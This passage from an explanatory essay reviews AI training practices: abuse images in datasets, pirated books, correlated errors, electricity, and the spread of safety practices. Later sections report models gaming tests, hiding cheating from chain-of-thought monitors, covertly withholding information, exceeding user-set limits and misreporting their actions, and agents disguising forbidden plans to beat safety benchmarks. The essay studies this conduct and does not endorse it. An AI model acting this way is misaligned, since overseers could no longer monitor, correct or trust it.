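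It is unclear how much these images affected any model. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but an image generator can also produce such images by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Every further copy of the images continues the abuse of the children's privacy, whether or not the images affected a model.

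LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version eight months later. LAION (2024) compared its links with about 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 matches. It calls this an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. Even the upper bound is only about one link in 2.6 million, far too few to affect an accuracy test, and removing them barely reduced performance. The links had stayed in because LAION's filters missed them and the tests that made the dataset attractive to other developers did not check for them.

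Because these images are illegal to possess, the law forced a correction here, but only after someone had found them. Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, whereas outsiders cannot search a company's private data in the same way. LAION and the child protection organisations did most of the cleaning, and by then other developers had already trained their models. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for making explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face until August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway, the company whose account hosted the model, removed it days after a researcher asked why it was still there. Runway said it had planned to retire the model anyway.

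404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* describes a similar finding in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers used to train programs to detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 120 images of known victims in the collection. By then, more than 250 academic works had used or cited it.

Large companies now say they scan their training data for such images. In 2025, Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the US. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had removed the material before training and had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, so many of the reports were false alarms. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says that none of them contained actionable information. The Star's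 *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon had got the data from outside sources and said it had no details of where the images came from. Scanning therefore kept illegal images out of Amazon's models, but it didn't help the police find the abusers or have the originals taken down. Recording each image's source would mainly help the victims, and a developer gains much less from that than from a clean dataset.

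### Pirated books

Books are good training material for language models because they are long, edited and varied. Buying and scanning millions of them is slow, but pirate libraries offer them as free downloads. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from two such libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and kept them in a central collection. Meta faces a lawsuit over books from pirate libraries.

American copyright law allows some copying without permission, known as fair use. Judges pay particular attention to whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not.

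Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, before legal fees and any split between authors and publishers. By April, copyright owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works. Some objectors have appealed, as Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes.

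Anthropic's settlement is the best evidence that courts can make a developer pay for harm to others. If a copy of a book costs $20, Anthropic will have paid about 150 times what it would have spent on buying the book, so a rival that calculates its expected costs should buy its books. But the payment penalizes how Anthropic got the books, and under Alsup's ruling a developer that buys one copy of each owes the authors nothing more for training on them. Owners of works not on the settlement's list can still sue, and the settlement does not cover what the models write or anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025.

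Whether training itself wrongs authors is still disputed. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by thirteen authors, because they had no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that he also expected such copying to be illegal in many other cases, so that companies would generally have to pay. Weld's *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (2026) reports that the authors cannot appeal yet and are still pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them.

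An appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached a different result on 29 September 2026. It held that a start-up called ROSS Intelligence had no right to train its legal search tool on 2,243 summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a research service. The court found that the copying harmed a developing market for licences to train on such summaries. It also said the case differs from those about chatbots because ROSS's tool could not write new text.

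OpenAI's case in New York may settle more. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag, a law professor who supports the company's position, argues that training is a highly transformative use and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. If he is right about licensing, a rule that required it would stop some training instead of making developers pay for the content. Both sides had filed their final arguments by late November, according to The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and the judge had yet to rule.

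Litigation may also discourage developers from disclosing their training data, because a company that lists its data shows potential plaintiffs what they could sue over. Developers of open models were already disclosing less about their data before the $1.5 billion settlement, which gives them another reason to keep that information private.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A hospital or a bank might buy a second AI model to check the first. This works only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Developers who use the same web pages, network designs and training methods may produce models that fail on the same questions, and a customer cannot tell this from each model's accuracy.

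Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 multiple-choice questions, which have three wrong options each, and each model gets 1,000 wrong. A person reviews every question on which the models disagree, so an error gets through only if both give the same wrong answer.

| How the two models err | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, picking wrong options at random | 100 | 33 |
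| On unrelated questions, but matching 60% of the time when both are wrong | 100 | 60 |
| On many of the same questions, and matching 60% of the time | 400 | 240 |

With independent models, the check misses 33 of the first model's 1,000 errors. In the last row, the second model also gets 400 of those 1,000 questions wrong, and the check misses 240 errors, about seven times as many. The models in both pairs are 90% accurate.

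*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the 60% figure by taking questions that two models had both got wrong and counting how often they had chosen the same answer. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

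Models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and a shared architecture added about 8 more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' results on HELM imply that two models from different companies would match about 74% of the time if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer that picks recipes for accuracy may therefore also make its model's mistakes more similar to those of rival models.

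Shared training practices are a plausible cause of this, but the study did not measure how much training data the models had in common. Some wrong answers are also nearly right, and any capable model may tend to give them, however its developer trained it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish these near misses from other errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found this pattern. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

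Similar mistakes can affect how developers choose recipes, because many developers use one model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it would have gotten wrong itself. A developer who relies on such a judge could reject a recipe for correcting one of the judge's errors.

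The harm to outsiders is easiest to see in hiring. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real CVs against real job descriptions, then simulated employers who interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all of them used one model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview.

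However, some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and employers usually keep making offers until they fill their places. In a simulation that allowed for this, applicants who got jobs were happier with them when every employer used the same model, because the top applicants could choose between many offers. Employers did best with the newest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. Using similar models weakens the protection people expect from a second opinion, but Kim and colleagues' results don't show that it makes a job market worse overall.

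Developers bear very little of this harm. An applicant whom 20 employers turn down has no single company to blame, and no developer acting alone can fix the resemblance between its model and everyone else's. New York City requires companies to audit hiring software, but Kim and colleagues found few studies of what happens when many employers share it. Price could help, since customers who want a second opinion should pay more for a model that errs differently, but they would need to know which models err alike. Leaderboards already have the model answers needed to work this out, and Kim and colleagues urge their operators to publish the results. Developers are also becoming more alike as adapted open models drift towards English and shorter model cards, which no score records.

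### Electricity

Longer reasoning and larger training runs both raise scores on maths and coding, and both use more electricity. A model does a similar amount of calculation for each token it writes, so an answer with ten times as many tokens needs very roughly ten times as much energy.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that consumption grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% in data centres that focus on AI. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that total electricity demand grew by 3%. Data centres accounted for about 1.5% of world demand in 2025, and the IEA expects that share to double by 2030.

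These figures do not separate out the electricity that training practices are responsible for. Data centres also store photos, run websites and process payments, so AI's share is at most 1.5%. The IEA's summary does not divide that share between training models and using them. The 50% growth cannot be attributed to training alone either, because the main AI companies also reported that their active users had tripled in a year.

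Someone could calculate how a single recipe affects electricity use. Suppose a new reward requires an extra 20 gigawatt-hours for training and leads the model to reason for longer, which raises the electricity for an average answer from 0.3 to 3 watt-hours. At a billion questions a day, the longer answers would use an extra 2.7 gigawatt-hours daily, exceeding the extra electricity for training in about a week. A count of training energy alone would miss most of the effect. To do this calculation for a real recipe, outsiders would need figures that companies seldom publish, and the IEA has asked for more systematic disclosure. GRPO's length division made wrong answers longer, a rare case in which the extra electricity was entirely wasted.

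Price discourages energy use more than it discourages the other harms, because developers pay for every kilowatt-hour. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But developers have also introduced uses such as reasoning, video and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Total energy use can still rise if a lower price per task leads people to run many more and larger tasks.

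It is also uncertain whether the total effect is bad. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more energy by 2035 than it expects all data centres to consume in 2030, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. But those savings would come from AI in general, so they don't justify every training recipe that makes answers longer.

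Where governments do not charge for emissions, a developer's electricity bill leaves out some of the damage they cause. The bill may also leave out part of the cost of new power lines and power stations. Data centres often reserve more grid capacity than they need at first. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines for a data centre that then uses half the power it reserved. If the utility recovers the cost through a charge on each unit of electricity, other customers will pay part of the developer's share, but if it charges for reserved capacity, the developer pays whether or not it uses the power. Where the grid has spare capacity, a new data centre can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs. How much of the cost the developer pays therefore depends heavily on local regulators' rules for electricity charges.

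## Do safety practices spread too?

Developers can copy a published remedy for a harmful training practice as easily as they copied the practice. Whether they do seems to depend largely on how it benefits them. RLHF spread because it made models more useful as well as more truthful, but many precautions have no benefit that customers would notice, and some slow the developer down.

### Training on written principles

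RLHF needs people to compare thousands of answers, and the standards they apply are never written into the training. In 2022 Anthropic published an alternative called constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which guides reinforcement learning much as in RLHF.

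This method had commercial advantages. A model's judgements cost far less than people's, and a company that wants different standards can start by editing a document. Anthropic also wanted its model to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of giving evasive answers, which makes the assistant less irritating to use.

OpenAI later developed a related method called deliberative alignment, which teaches the model the company's safety policies and trains it to reason through the relevant ones before answering. Under earlier methods, models had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples, and they often handled unfamiliar requests badly. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o3 and o4-mini models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) describes both methods as common among leading developers.

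That doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, because the two methods differ. In constitutional AI, the principles mainly determine which answers the model trains on, while in deliberative alignment the model learns to consult the rules itself. OpenAI may have built on a published idea, as Edison did with Reis's telephone, or arrived at written policies independently. Either way, training on written rules became more common without any law requiring it.

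Developers can also use a method they already use for commercial reasons to reduce harms that customers rarely see. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The two organisations trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written specification that prohibits such behaviour. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the rate may have fallen partly because the models got better at recognising tests.

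### Stories about well-behaved AI

The text used to pretrain language models includes a great deal about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI might deceive people. Tice and colleagues tested whether this text affects how models behave. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on similar text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced important decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's, often after considering and rejecting the bad option.

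Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model could make its successor follow the developers' goals or secretly give the successor its own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The remaining scenarios tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

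| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The benefit persisted after fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers could use the method without retraining from scratch, because adding the documents in the last 1% of the base model's training achieved most of the improvement.

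Average accuracy on seven capability tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the documents were added. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were included throughout training. Tice and colleagues call the overall loss minimal, and some of it may be due to chance, since they lacked the resources to repeat the training runs. But a team choosing between recipes by average benchmark score might well reject one that loses two to four points, especially if nobody on the team measures how the model behaves in such scenarios.

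A safety team also has reasons to hesitate. The models were small, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Reinforcement learning could weaken the effect, and Tice and colleagues did not use it. The method also did not prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of unsafe examples. Anthropic's coding model became misaligned in a similar way after it learned to cheat.

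Other developers can easily try the method, because Tice and colleagues released their models, documents and tests. Outsiders have a harder time telling who uses it, because a developer would need to change only about 1% of its training text, and many developers no longer disclose what that text contains. OpenAI changed the pretraining data for GPT-6 Astra partly to improve the model's behavior, but that could mean adding documents like Tice and colleagues', removing others or something else.

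### Hiding a model's reasoning from its graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch plans to cheat or deceive. During reinforcement learning, a model often grades the answers. If the grader also sees the reasoning and gives lower marks for mentions of cheating, the model being trained may learn to stop mentioning cheating but keep doing it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore treat letting graders see the reasoning as an error.

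This rule makes training harder, and customers see no benefit from it. The grader loses information that could help it detect a bad answer, and engineers have to check that no part of a complicated training system passes the reasoning to the grader.

Both companies have broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several cases at Anthropic. In the latest, a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication caused exposure during the training of Opus 4. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI built a program to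 detect such exposure, ran it on past training, and found that graders had seen reasoning during the training of several recent models.

So both companies adopted the rule without also having reliable ways to follow it. Choosing recipes by performance would not have exposed the errors, because a model can score just as well at maths and code when its grader has access to its reasoning.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's investigation before publication. OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that the exposure did little harm. Seeing the models' reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' marks, and a test of how well that reasoning revealed misconduct gave steady results throughout the affected training. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion but explained how these checks could miss something important.

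The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned harmful aims in one in 1,000 of those and lost marks only when it did. That would be 15 attempts in every million overall, too few to show up in OpenAI's checks. Yet training runs at leading companies are so large that even this small share could exceed the amount of training in almost any published experiment on the subject. To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know the size of the run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

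The reviewer thought the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. But he wrote that the investigation would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI on details such as how many attempts its staff read and what they found.

A lapse may also affect later models. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, so a new model could inherit an old model's habit of leaving things out, even if its own graders never saw any reasoning. Grading only the final answers can also change the reasoning. Redwood Research therefore warns against focusing too heavily on the rule that graders shouldn't see reasoning.

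OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now measures, during training and before launch, how reliably monitors can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions. If OpenAI rejects training recipes that lower this measure, it will have a reason to drop practices that hide misconduct, even when they improve other scores.

### Making safety the score

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked as researchers and were judged mainly by how much safer they made a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce one kind of bad behaviour at a time, as measured by three to five benchmarks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. It then posted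 its score and code on a forum where the other agents could build on them. Each team worked for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect one. If a model behaves well 40% of the time, a method that raises this to 70% closes half the gap. They combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve all of them. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would get 40%, and one that made no progress on one benchmark would get zero, however well it did on the other. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge or its ability to do maths or follow instructions.

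| Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Revealing private information | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims a source does not support | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

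These scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many noisy results. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all of the longer simulated conversations that another program used to provoke bad behaviour.

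The improvements did not carry over in this way when the agents had only one benchmark. The experiment therefore supports the conditional view that selection produces the conduct developers measure. It also suggests that measuring a behaviour in several ways can improve it in situations no one tested.

Copying seems to have helped the agents. In trials on sycophancy, a team closed 23.3% of the gap with the shared forum and 17.1% without it. In another comparison, a team closed 29.4% with a review of earlier research and 20.7% without one. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of the differences. The agents had a reason to reduce sycophancy and quickly took up a published remedy, with 98% of their methods following the approach of one earlier paper.

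Selecting for safety scores also encouraged some cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score, much as a company can enter several copies of a model on a leaderboard. Other agents imitated the benchmarks' format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from these 39 attempts. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

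They also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, so the comparison was uneven.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. But Sonnet had been optimising for the same kind of test that produced these figures, and the test covered only the ten chosen behaviours.

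The agents can only work on harms that someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which Brennan and colleagues expect good conduct to fade. The results suggest that remedies for known faults may soon be easy to find, but a developer would still have to decide to use them and accept any loss of performance that the three capability tests missed.

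### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model completed complex tasks better than its predecessor, but it was worse at staying within the limits users set and at reporting what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It was also less likely to give up before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," she said, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

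The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had behaved much better in OpenAI's tests than the model before it. A developer can evidently improve a model's behavior in one version and lose some of that improvement in the next.

The cancellation shows that a bad safety result can now stop a launch at OpenAI, which it could not do when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. But cancelling a release does not necessarily change the company's training practices. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. If OpenAI finds that a particular reward caused the problem and drops it, the cancellation will have changed how it trains models. If it only adds more training to suppress the behaviour, the original cause could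 remain and affect later models.

Cancelling the model did fairly little commercial harm. OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September and another, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), only weeks after the cancelled model's planned release date. A company can reject a model more easily if it has others to sell.

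OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. It prepares safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These steps are more likely to affect which training practices stay in use, because engineers have a reason to avoid a training method whose models keep failing review. OpenAI admits that the new requirements slow releases, so a rival that skips them could release models sooner.

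In February 2026, however, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. This fits the pessimists' expectation that companies will abandon precautions that could leave them behind competitors. But the pledge concerned whether the company would keep developing models, not how it would train them, so removing it did not directly make any training recipe more common.

### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same, but the companies have carried out the promise differently.

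Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR staff received office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of the models' design.

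OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each for a narrow task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's safety tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

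Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the evaluators can see. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

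Despite these limits, the evaluators could affect which training practices survive. Apollo plans to use training data and records of changes to the training to check whether OpenAI rewarded models for undermining their developers. It will also judge whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to do so. Redwood Research could not settle these questions from outside. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish a report on the training incentives, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

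Other developers may still learn too little to fix their own training methods. Anthropic considers some training information too commercially sensitive to publish. If an evaluator reports that a reward encouraged deception but cannot describe the reward, a rival using a similar one might not realise the finding applies to it. Thezvi also points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

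Governments are adding pressure. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its programme. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control in 80 incidents, and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight.

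A law requiring audits could keep evaluators in place after public attention moved on. Its effect on training practices would depend on what the auditors had to examine. Tests of a finished model might have caught the faults that OpenAI itself found in GPT-6.1 Astra, but an auditor would need access to training records to find out that graders had seen 8% of a model's reasoning.
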